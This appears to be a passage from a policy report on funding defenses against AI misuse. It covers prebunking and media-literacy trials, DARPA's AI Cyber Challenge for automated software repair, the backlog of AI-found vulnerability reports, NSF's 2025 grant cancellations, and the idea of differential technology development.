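Education has the best experiments of any part of resilience. Media literacy training teaches people how to judge sources and claims. Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it, usually with a harmless example. Researchers often measure "discernment", the difference between how accurate people rate true headlines and how accurate they rate false ones.

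*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested tips modeled on a Facebook campaign. Randomly chosen participants saw the tips, and then all participants rated headlines. In the United States, the share of people who considered false headlines accurate fell from 32% to 24%, and discernment improved by 26.5%. Discernment improved by 17.5% in a highly educated Indian sample but not at all in a mostly rural one. The American improvement was still measurable several weeks later, but the Indian one had disappeared.

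The best-known prebunking trial outside a laboratory used short YouTube advertisements about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, compared viewers with similar users who hadn't seen the videos. Within about a day, YouTube asked each person one question about a manipulative message. Viewers recognized the technique about 5% more often, and a view could cost as little as five US cents. The small effect is more believable than a large one from a laboratory, where participants know they are in a study. The trial didn't test whether viewers became less likely to share false posts.

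Public money paid for some of the games that teach people to recognize misinformation. The US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security supported *Harmony Square*, in which players spread political disinformation in an imaginary town. The British Cabinet Office worked with Cambridge researchers on *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 falsehoods. *Towards psychological herd immunity* (Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) found that players became better at recognizing manipulative posts and that the improvement lasted at least a week.

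How long the effect of a misinformation game lasts depends partly on how often researchers test the players. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues had people play either *Bad News*, a game about becoming a disinformation tycoon, or Tetris as a control. The effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but it was no longer statistically significant after two months without testing. The tests apparently worked as reminders, so a trial with frequent follow-ups will overstate how long the effect would last in ordinary life.

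The effects of public education fade too, so funders have to budget for repeating it. If the YouTube videos also stopped working after two months, showing one video to 50 million adults six times a year at five cents a view would cost $15 million annually for a modest benefit. That is more than the total announced for the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

Longer, personal conversations may do more. Poland Insight describes an experiment with about 2,000 people, published in *Science* in 2024, in which conversations with an AI chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. This was debunking, since the participants already held the beliefs. It also takes time, which committed believers may not be willing to spend with a chatbot outside a study.

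### Doubting true stories as well

Critics object that training can make people more suspicious of everything, and the evidence supports this for at least some methods. Guess and colleagues found that their tips also reduced belief in mainstream headlines, though by less than belief in false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

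Better discernment doesn't settle the matter, because people see far more true items than false ones. Let *b* be the share of false items among everything a person reads, *F* the fall in belief in false items and *T* the fall in belief in true ones. Training reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*bF* > (1 − *b*)*T*

If 5% of items are false, *F* has to be more than 19 times as large as *T* for the training to prevent more mistakes than it causes. Guess and colleagues found an eight-point fall for false headlines, so a fall of just half a point for true ones would cause more mistakes than the tips prevented. This calculation understates the training's value because it counts every mistake equally, and believing in a fake cancer cure is much worse than doubting a true story about a football transfer. But as with detectors, a test with equal numbers of true and false items can make training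 look better than it is.

Researchers still disagree about whether prebunking games help people tell true news from false. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed earlier experiments using a method related to AUC, which distinguishes better discernment from a general tendency to call items false. In studies with comparable true and false items, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* players mostly became more likely to call everything false. However, in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) found across 33 experiments that inoculation improved discernment without making people generally more suspicious.

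The larger analysis deserves more weight on prebunking as a whole, although researchers who developed some of the methods helped write it. It doesn't show that every game works, or that the tips Hoes and colleagues tested do. Results also depend heavily on the test items, because a headline written to display the technique a game has just taught is easier to recognize than a plausible lie in neutral language. A ministry that pays for such training could have an independent team choose the items, use mostly true ones and retest participants after two months.

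## Funding automatic repair of software: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest to build systems that find flaws in software and repair them without human help. ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research, was DARPA's partner. The contest was a response to AI-assisted hacking, and its approach didn't require anyone to recognize an attack.

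### Repairing a weakness instead of recognizing an attack

A patch is a change to a program's code that removes a flaw. After someone installs a correct patch, every attack that relies on that flaw fails, however unusual it looks. A detector, by contrast, has to classify every new video, call or message, and it can be wrong each time. The patched program doesn't have to distinguish attackers from honest users, so nobody has to set a threshold and the base rate of attacks doesn't matter.

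Software flaws are also easier to verify than faked media. A developer can run a program on an input that makes it crash, apply the patch and run the program on the same input again. No comparable test exists for a suspicious video of unknown origin.

But patches wouldn't have helped the banks whose employees believed a cloned voice, since nobody had broken into the banks' software. A patch also removes only one flaw from a program that may contain many others, and developers add more as they write new code.

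### How an entry worked

Suppose a program for viewing medical scans sets aside memory for a picture of the size stated in the file. If the file contains more data than it should, a careless program may write the excess over something else in memory, and an attacker can sometimes exploit that. An entry would have dealt with the flaw in four steps:

1. Find it. Entries used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Most also had a language model read the code and suggest where flaws might be.
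2. Confirm it. The entry had to produce an input that made the program fail, which the organizers called a "proof of vulnerability".
3. Patch it. A language model worked out why the program failed and changed the code, in this case by adding a check on the size.
4. Check the patch. The entry rebuilt the program, tried the proof again and usually ran the project's own tests. Some entries also fuzzed the patched program.

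In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code and results of all seven finalists. Many of these researchers had competed on the winning team, though the organizers and members of two other teams also took part in the study.

Finalists also had to assess 13 warnings from conventional analysis tools, five of them false. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgment got seven of their 26 answers wrong. Three teams that relied mainly on proofs got two of 16 wrong but left many warnings unanswered. The second step matters because looking for flaws without a proof has the same problem with false alarms as looking for deepfakes.

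The fourth step is less reliable than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler coding agents repair the contest's flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% from one agent and 46% from the other. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Others hid a crash without removing its cause. The best contest entries got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong.

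Newer models have had similar trouble. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six real flaws and found that few patches fixed the whole problem without changing anything else. They chose complex flaws and, in some tests, gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so routine repairs probably go better. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026).

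### The final of August 2025

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge used simplified programs in a controlled setting, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by AIxCC's winning team. AIxCC used real open-source software, with scored challenges drawn from 24 projects, including curl, which transfers data over the internet. The organizers planted 63 flaws, most of them modeled on old ones. The systems then ran for about 143 hours, and the rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

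The table combines figures from DARPA (2024), DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues, who later counted more real flaws than DARPA had announced.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
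| Real flaws found | 1 | 18, later 25 |
| Real flaws patched | Not stated | 11, later 12 |

The 68% in the final is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA described it as a share of those identified. Better technology may not explain the whole improvement between the rounds, because the challenges and rules also changed.

The totals also combine the work of seven systems. The second-best, Trail of Bits' Buttercup, found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. Anyone who installed only Buttercup should therefore have expected it to find fewer than half of the flaws.

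Many of the flaws weren't especially hard to find or patch. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, and each of their simple agents could correctly patch about half. They calculated that a team applying such standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. But the entries also found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. For 15 of those, the entry only had to examine a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

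Reliability explained most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The second- and third-place systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably after one large project filled their disks. A laboratory test of finding and patching vulnerabilities would not have revealed that weakness.

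Team Atlanta received $4 million, Trail of Bits received $3 million, and Theori, an American and Korean security company, received $1.5 million. DARPA had planned $29.5 million in prizes for the whole contest.

DARPA's most quoted cost, about $152 per task, probably covers only the language models and leaves out other computing. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, including $82,000 on the models. The published scores imply roughly 400 to 700 successful tasks, which would put the full cost at about $500 to $900 each. The $82,000 alone comes to $152 each if there were about 540 successes, which is consistent with those scores. One repaired flaw could also count as several tasks, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as a successful proof, patch, assessment of a warning or "bundle" linking related findings.

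The full $359,000 comes to about $6,500 for each of the 55 flaws that the entries patched, 43 of them planted and 12 real. A single system might have cost less per flaw, because the seven often found the same ones. But that total doesn't include the two years the teams spent building their systems.

### Rules that favored transition

DARPA required teams to agree to release their systems under an approved open-source license in order to accept prizes and compete in the final. Four of the seven finalists had released their code by the day DARPA announced the winner. The rule prevents a company from taking public prize money and keeping the result to itself, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else can run the code.

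The scoring also rewarded what software developers need. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. A bundle, which linked related submissions, could gain or lose up to seven, because a wrong link wastes a developer's time. Teams also lost points for inaccurate submissions. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, and the penalty dropped it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million. SAFE's rankings gave deepfake detection teams much less reason to avoid false alarms. Still, a Cyber Challenge team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points, while a volunteer who received such patches would probably stop reading them.

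DARPA and ARPA-H then set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA reviewed proposals and followed the teams' contacts with maintainers, the people who look after a software project. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and earned $830,000.

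That is less than 3% of the planned prize money, yet it helped teams find more than three times as many real flaws as they found in the final. Some of the credit belongs to the earlier prizes, which paid for much of the development. But the extra money kept the teams working with outside users after the contest, the stage at which funding for DARPA's media forensics programs had dwindled.

### What was still in use in 2026

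Most of the confirmed use is by the teams themselves. The most recent information on several of them dates from around May 2026.

| Team | Known work since the final | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Found flaws in the U-Boot boot loader and Apache libraries | Helping to make the finalists' systems usable by others |
| Trail of Bits | Open-source software; medical devices, with the US health department | Active in spring 2026 |
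| Theori | Open-source software; sells its system, Xint, to businesses | New DARPA work announced in September 2026 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Found flaws in the Linux kernel | Active in spring 2026 |
| Shellphish, Fuzzing Brain, Lacrosse | Released their code | Later use unclear |

Theori comes closest to adoption, since businesses pay it to examine their products. However, one of its researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organizations. Some other organizations didn't see how the technology would work for them, thought their own staff were sufficient or couldn't get permission. *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026), a Business Wire press release about work on messaging apps that the military uses, is a sign of continued demand from the original funder.

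The released code has lasted less well. *OSS-CRS* (Open Source Security Foundation [OpenSSF], 2026), a presentation by a member of Team Atlanta, describes the finalists' systems as "largely unmaintained". Zhang and colleagues explain that teams built them for large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source developers need something cheap that runs on one computer. OSS-CRS is meant to solve this by providing a common way to run and combine the systems. OpenSSF adopted it in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). A future contest could require a small, documented version of each system before paying the last part of a prize.

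Zhang and colleagues reused the benchmark's 63 flaws to test general coding agents. The benchmark will become less informative if developers train new models on the published challenges and answers. In August 2025, DARPA promised to release the competition data within weeks, but Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for the official release when they published their study in 2026.

The teams have been the competition's most durable result. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for medical devices because the software in these devices usually comes without readable source code, so the health department is benefiting mainly from the team's experience rather than from the code that won second place.

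### Overtaken by general-purpose models

By 2026 a general-purpose language model could do much of the searching for software flaws that once required a specialized system. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software.

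Disclosures rose soon afterwards. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. AIxCC's finalists had found 83 in months of paid work, but the two counts cover very different numbers of people and programs.

The finalists argue that their specialized systems are cheaper than general-purpose models such as Claude. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and get little useful information. Trail of Bits, as a finalist, has an interest in saying so, and a fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same code and budget. The finalists' systems also rely on general-purpose models. About 94% of their spending on language models in the contest went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so better models improve the specialized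 systems too.

The contest's methods for confirming flaws and checking patches have remained more useful than its methods for finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues note that language models still report nonexistent problems and give inconsistent answers, so they need conventional tools to test their conclusions.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

As flaws became easier to find, checking and repairing them became the main delay. The security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found that Anthropic had marked 217 AI-found flaws as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

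Anthropic (2026) reports a higher number of fixes, 629, on its public dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The higher number is therefore the better estimate of repairs, but even by that count most reported flaws have no fix. The earlier figures below come from a mailing-list post on Openwall's website (2026).

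| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled while the backlog tripled. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after early September, so maintainers had had less than two months to deal with many of them. The ledger doesn't cover flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products in the article, which may explain the harsh tone.

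Some of the reports will never lead to a fix because they are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that independent check. The maintainer of curl, one of the projects in the AIxCC final, had assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Curl is only one project, but it shows how a company can save its own reviewers time by leaving the checking to maintainers.

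The backlog is small enough for a funder to reduce. If checking a report and releasing any necessary fix takes ten hours, the 4,458 unpatched reports would need about 45,000 hours, or roughly 25 people working for a year. At $150,000 per person, the work would cost about $3.7 million, an eighth of AIxCC's planned prize money. Hiring the right people would be harder than finding the money, because few outsiders know a given project well enough to change it safely.

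Better reports would also help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Another option is to remove exposed code that users don't need, which can eliminate flaws nobody has found yet. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls this "the one thing that reliably works" in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026).

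A patch also protects only those who install it. Power plants and hospitals often use customized equipment on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends installing patches automatically wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable. DARPA's program manager told Cybersecurity Dive that conversations with infrastructure organizations tend to focus on testing patches, which suggests that the contest's technology for testing patches may be more useful to them than its technology for finding more flaws.

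### The same tools in attackers' hands

Maintainers and criminals can use the same tools to find software flaws, and AIxCC's release rule made its tools available to both. Keeping the seven systems secret would protect less now than it might have in 2025. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports growing concern among researchers about the hacking ability of cheaper general models.

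Defenders can reply that a patch lasts. An attacker has to keep finding usable flaws, while a correct repair permanently removes one from every computer that receives it. This is a real advantage over a deepfake detector, which needs rebuilding as generators change. But it depends on how soon people install the patch. If an attacker has a chance *r* of independently finding a particular flaw each month, and installation takes *t* months, then

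chance that an attacker finds it before the patch is in place = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

If *r* is 2%, the chance is 2% after one month and about 22% after a year. If better attackers' tools raise *r* to 10%, the chance is 10% after one month and about 72% after a year. Faster installation therefore becomes more valuable as these tools improve.

According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), different people and models are increasingly finding the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret while its maintainer works on it. From January 2027, the company will therefore normally give maintainers 30 days before it discloses a serious flaw and 45 days for others, instead of 90. It will negotiate longer deadlines for some flaws that nobody can repair so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

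There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting the flaws found through Anthropic's program. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of 442 publicly registered flaws credited to the company. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than advertised, but defenders may instead have repaired the dangerous ones in time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many vulnerable computers remained unpatched and whether attackers had tried to break into them.

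## When governments cancel or redirect the work

Governments can end a defensive program for reasons other than technical failure. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, cancelled grants on disinformation and deepfake detection because the subjects no longer matched its priorities, without accusing the researchers of doing poor work.

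### The track on trust and authenticity

In 2021 NSF chose 12 teams for Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems, a research track in its Convergence Accelerator, a program meant to turn research into usable products. Each team got about $750,000 and nine months to develop an idea into a proof of concept, and had to find partners who could help put the result into practice and sustain it. Six teams then won $5 million each for a second phase. These awards add up to $39 million, the total given in *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), an article in The Federalist, a conservative magazine hostile to the program.

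Most of the projects were about resilience, and few dealt specifically with synthetic content. The University of Wisconsin–Madison built Course Correct, which helped journalists find and answer false claims. The Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust (ARTT) suggested replies for people in difficult online discussions, such as those about vaccines. WiseDex, from the University of Michigan, was meant to help platforms enforce their rules on misinformation. A sixth of the second-phase money went to an anti-fraud project, described in the University at Buffalo's *UB-led team receives $5 million to help older adults spot online scams* (2022). The project's researchers had spent the first phase meeting older people in New York and South Carolina to learn how they fell for online deception.

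### The censorship dispute

In February 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee, accused NSF of paying for AI-powered "censorship and propaganda tools". He argued that the government and technology companies could use them to restrict some viewpoints and promote others, in real time and at huge scale. His main exhibit, included in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), was the WiseDex team's pitch to NSF, which offered to help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan also objected to proposals that singled out veterans, older adults and rural communities as needing help, which he took to mean that the researchers thought these people were stupid.

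Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, dismissed the hearing as another round of conspiracy theories and spent much of her opening statement on Donald Trump's plans for a second term. Democrats on the House Science Committee responded more directly. *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, described the investigation as intimidation of scientists and pointed out that the Science Committee had exclusive jurisdiction over NSF.

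The most detailed reply from a researcher came from Michael Wagner, who led the Wisconsin project. In PBS Wisconsin's *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison* (2025), he said the team looked for networks of people sharing a claim that might be false. If at least three independent fact-checks or studies had refuted the claim, the team wrote a message with accurate information and bought advertisements to show it to people who had seen the false claim. The team then measured whether this helped. It didn't ask platforms to take anything down.

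This is a good answer to the charge of removing speech, but Jordan had also complained about promoting viewpoints. Wagner's team used public money to advertise its corrections, and somebody had to choose which claims to correct. The rule about three independent sources limits that choice but doesn't eliminate it. But governments have long paid for public health advertisements, which few people call censorship.

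WiseDex fits Jordan's description better, because a platform could have used its judgments to remove posts. But the platform would have made that decision, and NSF turned down the project's application for the second phase. Neither Jordan's opening statement nor The Federalist's article identifies a post that any of the 12 tools removed. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *'Misinformation' Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding* says the committee found that, after critical news coverage in 2023, the track's program manager suggested taking its videos off YouTube. If that is right, NSF made the program harder to defend.

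### The terminations of April 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF announced that it would no longer support research to combat misinformation "that could be used to infringe" on Americans' constitutionally protected speech (*Updates on priorities*, 2025). This wording applies even if the research has not been used that way, and someone could misuse almost any tool that separates true content from false.

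The National Science Foundation (NSF) canceled around 430 grants worth $328 million within days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, claimed 402 canceled grants and $233 million in savings. The savings figure may be lower partly because researchers had already spent some of the money. Many of the grants aimed to widen access to science education. Nearly two dozen covered disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled equipment and cybersecurity scholarships, so defenses against AI misuse were a small part of the total.

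The canceled grants included Wagner's, worth $5 million, and, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025), one for a Boston University project on getting social media users to verify the sources of their posts. A postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington who was testing ways to counter online misinformation lost a two-year fellowship after eight months.

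Researchers could not appeal to NSF, which reasoned that they had nothing to dispute because it had alleged no deficiency in their work. Some went to court, with mixed results. A federal judge in California ordered NSF to reinstate certain grants in June. In September, another judge declined to stop the termination of more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*). Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) counted 417 NSF grants as "possibly reinstated" by October, but it isn't clear how many of those concerned disinformation or deepfakes. Restoring the money doesn't always restore the project. NSF had to provide guidance for reinstated grants whose lead researcher had left or whose work had fallen far behind.

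### Which tools survived

The Federalist asked most of the 12 teams about their projects and published their answers on April 2, 2025, about two weeks before the terminations. The table combines those answers with later information. We assume that the $5 million ARTT reported as "startup funding" was its second-phase NSF award.

| Project | NSF money | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| ARTT | $5.75m | Moved to a new non-profit, Discourse Labs, in 2024 |
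| Course Correct, later Chime In | $5.75m | Active until NSF terminated the grant in April 2025; later position unclear |
| Expert Voices Together, for journalists and researchers facing harassment | $5.75m | Based at the non-profit Right To Be in 2025; activity unconfirmed |
| Deception Awareness and Resilience Training, games about scams | $5.75m | Looking for people over 60 to test the games in late 2024; later position unclear |
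| Co-Designing for Trust, on information literacy | $5.75m | Winding down in April 2025 as its grant ended |
| Co-Insights, on misinformation aimed at Asian Americans | $5.75m | Finished in 2024 |
| Six projects without a second phase | $0.75m each | WiseDex and TrustFinder inactive; no confirmed use of the others |

The 2025 cuts don't explain the whole track's poor survival. Wagner's is the only second-phase grant in the track that NSF is known to have terminated. Most of the other projects with a known ending stopped because they didn't win more funding or their grants ran out. ARTT is the only tool with clear evidence of a new home.

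The Federalist concluded that taxpayers had paid tens of millions of dollars for "nothing at all" except temporary jobs. The four projects whose teams called them finished, inactive or winding down had received about $13 million. One of them, Co-Insights, produced peer-reviewed papers. But the magazine's criticism is reasonable when applied to the tools, since there is little public evidence that people outside the teams regularly used any of the 12 tools.

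Political decisions can also eliminate a tool's intended user. On April 16, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the closure of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, again citing free speech. The center was the only office DARPA had publicly named as a possible user of SemaFor's tools, so SemaFor would have needed another user even if the tools had worked perfectly there.

### Promised money that is hard to trace

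The US government pledged $3.8 million of the Network's $11 million through USAID, which it closed in 2025. It is unclear whether USAID spent any of the money. In November 2024, two months before Trump took office, NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch described USAID as "designating" the money for that fiscal year, but it named no recipient, country or project.

Federal spending records could settle part of the question by showing which AI grants USAID made after the announcement and how much the recipients received before the agency closed. But a grant for AI skills might have included nothing on synthetic content. Until someone finds a payment, the safest figure for this part of the pledge is zero.

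Congress has also written prize competitions on deepfake detection and watermarking into defense laws, but it is similarly unclear whether any agency held them. An evaluator shouldn't list these prizes beside contests such as the AI Cyber Challenge without evidence that an agency funded them, published rules and paid a winner.

### New names and new priorities

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of government, but with different priorities. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had made watermarking a focus, to help people tell synthetic content from real. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI would now concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Nextgov/FCW's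 *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

CAISI also got the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. That could include Europe's rules on marking AI content, which apply to American companies. If so, the institute would be opposing rules that require the kind of technology its first director had promoted.

About a month after the change, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its research agenda on synthetic content and didn't list the United States as a supporter. The timing suggests that the new priorities were why, but the Network doesn't give a reason. The absence had no direct financial effect, since the agenda isn't binding, but an American researcher can't cite the agenda as evidence of what the US government wants to fund.

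In May 2026 NIST, which houses CAISI, also dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium. The consortium had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National reports that the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on how to measure and evaluate AI. NIST invited new members and said the consortium would continue "some of its previous work", but did not make clear which parts it would drop.

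Testing for national security purposes grew. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a group coordinating AI model tests across the government had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST also kept its contests for generators and detectors, and its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025) still listed challenges for text, images and code that month.

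The text round's work on believable but misleading accounts is close to the research that NSF refuses to fund. The agencies may differ because NIST measures how well software performs and doesn't try to change what the public believes. A funder worried about political opposition might therefore find tests easier to defend than campaigns to correct false claims. But NSF's cancelled grants included work on deepfake detection, so a technical subject gave its grantees little protection.

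The British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, four months before the American change, but kept funding work on misuse. The Challenge Fund opened the next month and later paid for Full Fact's study of AI-generated misinformation, a subject that NSF had by then ruled out. The second phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants hasn't appeared, but there is no sign that the new name was the cause. Both institutes dropped the word "safety", so their funding calls and awards after the change are probably a better guide to what they support than their names.

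### Protections a funder can build in

An open license lets other people continue the work if the funder withdraws, but the evidence that they do is modest. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists released their systems under such licenses, and most of the code still went unmaintained. A license covers only what a team has already published, so unpublished work can be lost when a grant ends without warning. NSF waived the final reports for terminated grants and asked only for a summary of progress and a list of costs within 30 days. A funder could instead require teams to publish code, data and instructions every few months, so that a sudden cancellation would leave at most a few months of work undocumented.

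The copies should be somewhere the funder doesn't control. In April 2025 a union representing NSF staff said it had learned that DOGE planned to delete the terminated grants from the agency's public database. Whether or not DOGE did so, a team that relies on its funder's website to preserve its results is taking an unnecessary risk.

There is better evidence for naming a maintainer. ARTT had moved to Discourse Labs before the terminations, and the software firm CoLab says on an undated page, *Discourse Labs*, that it builds and supports the toolkit. The European verification plugin, which the news agency AFP is responsible for, has lasted longer. Responsibility for Expert Voices Together was unclear. Right To Be referred The Federalist's questions about it to George Washington University, which didn't reply.

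Two funders are safer than one only if the project can keep running on half its budget. If each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is only 4%, but the chance of losing at least one is 36%. Two agencies of the same government are also likely to withdraw together, as the events of April 2025 suggest. The Network's pledge was better protected in this respect because most of its money came from outside the US government, though the partner countries that USAID meant to help may have lost all their support.

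None of these cases properly tests the value of setting aside money for upkeep. Discourse Labs must be paying for ARTT somehow, but its funding sources since the NSF grant ended aren't public. Setting aside 5% of a $5 million grant would provide $250,000, perhaps enough for one engineer for a year or more. The timing of the payment would matter as much as the amount. NSF reimbursed terminated projects only for costs up to the termination date, so they would have lost any upkeep money planned for the years after the grant. To protect that money, a funder would have to pay the maintainer early, where the law allows it, and let the maintainer keep the money if the grant is terminated.

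## Estimating what a program achieved and whether it favored defense

A program can survive a change of government without making anyone safer. To judge its value, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it and whether its results helped defenders more than attackers. Most arguments for funding such programs draw on differential development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to the harmful ones they counter.

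### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while holding back biological weapons. Bostrom considered work that advances attack and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its enemies.

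Some historical evidence supports Bostrom's doubts about bans. Sandberg finds in *Differential Technology Development* that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and a single body makes and enforces the decision. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. Voice-cloning software is just as easy to copy and has many legitimate customers, so a ban on it would probably fail too.

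In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators, using low-emission energy as their model. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, for example by adding a consent check to a voice-cloning service. Defensive technologies, such as deepfake detectors, reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less risk. The approach works only if a funder can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which Sandbrink and colleagues judged "sometimes viable". In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) kept that cautious conclusion but renamed the idea.

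Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that quantum computers can't break. Researchers know what kind of attack to expect, and organizations such as Google and the US National Security Agency are trying to put the new encryption in place before anyone can carry out that attack. Deepfake detection is harder because nobody knows what traces the next video generator will leave, so developers can prepare to some extent but usually have to wait until the new fakes appear.

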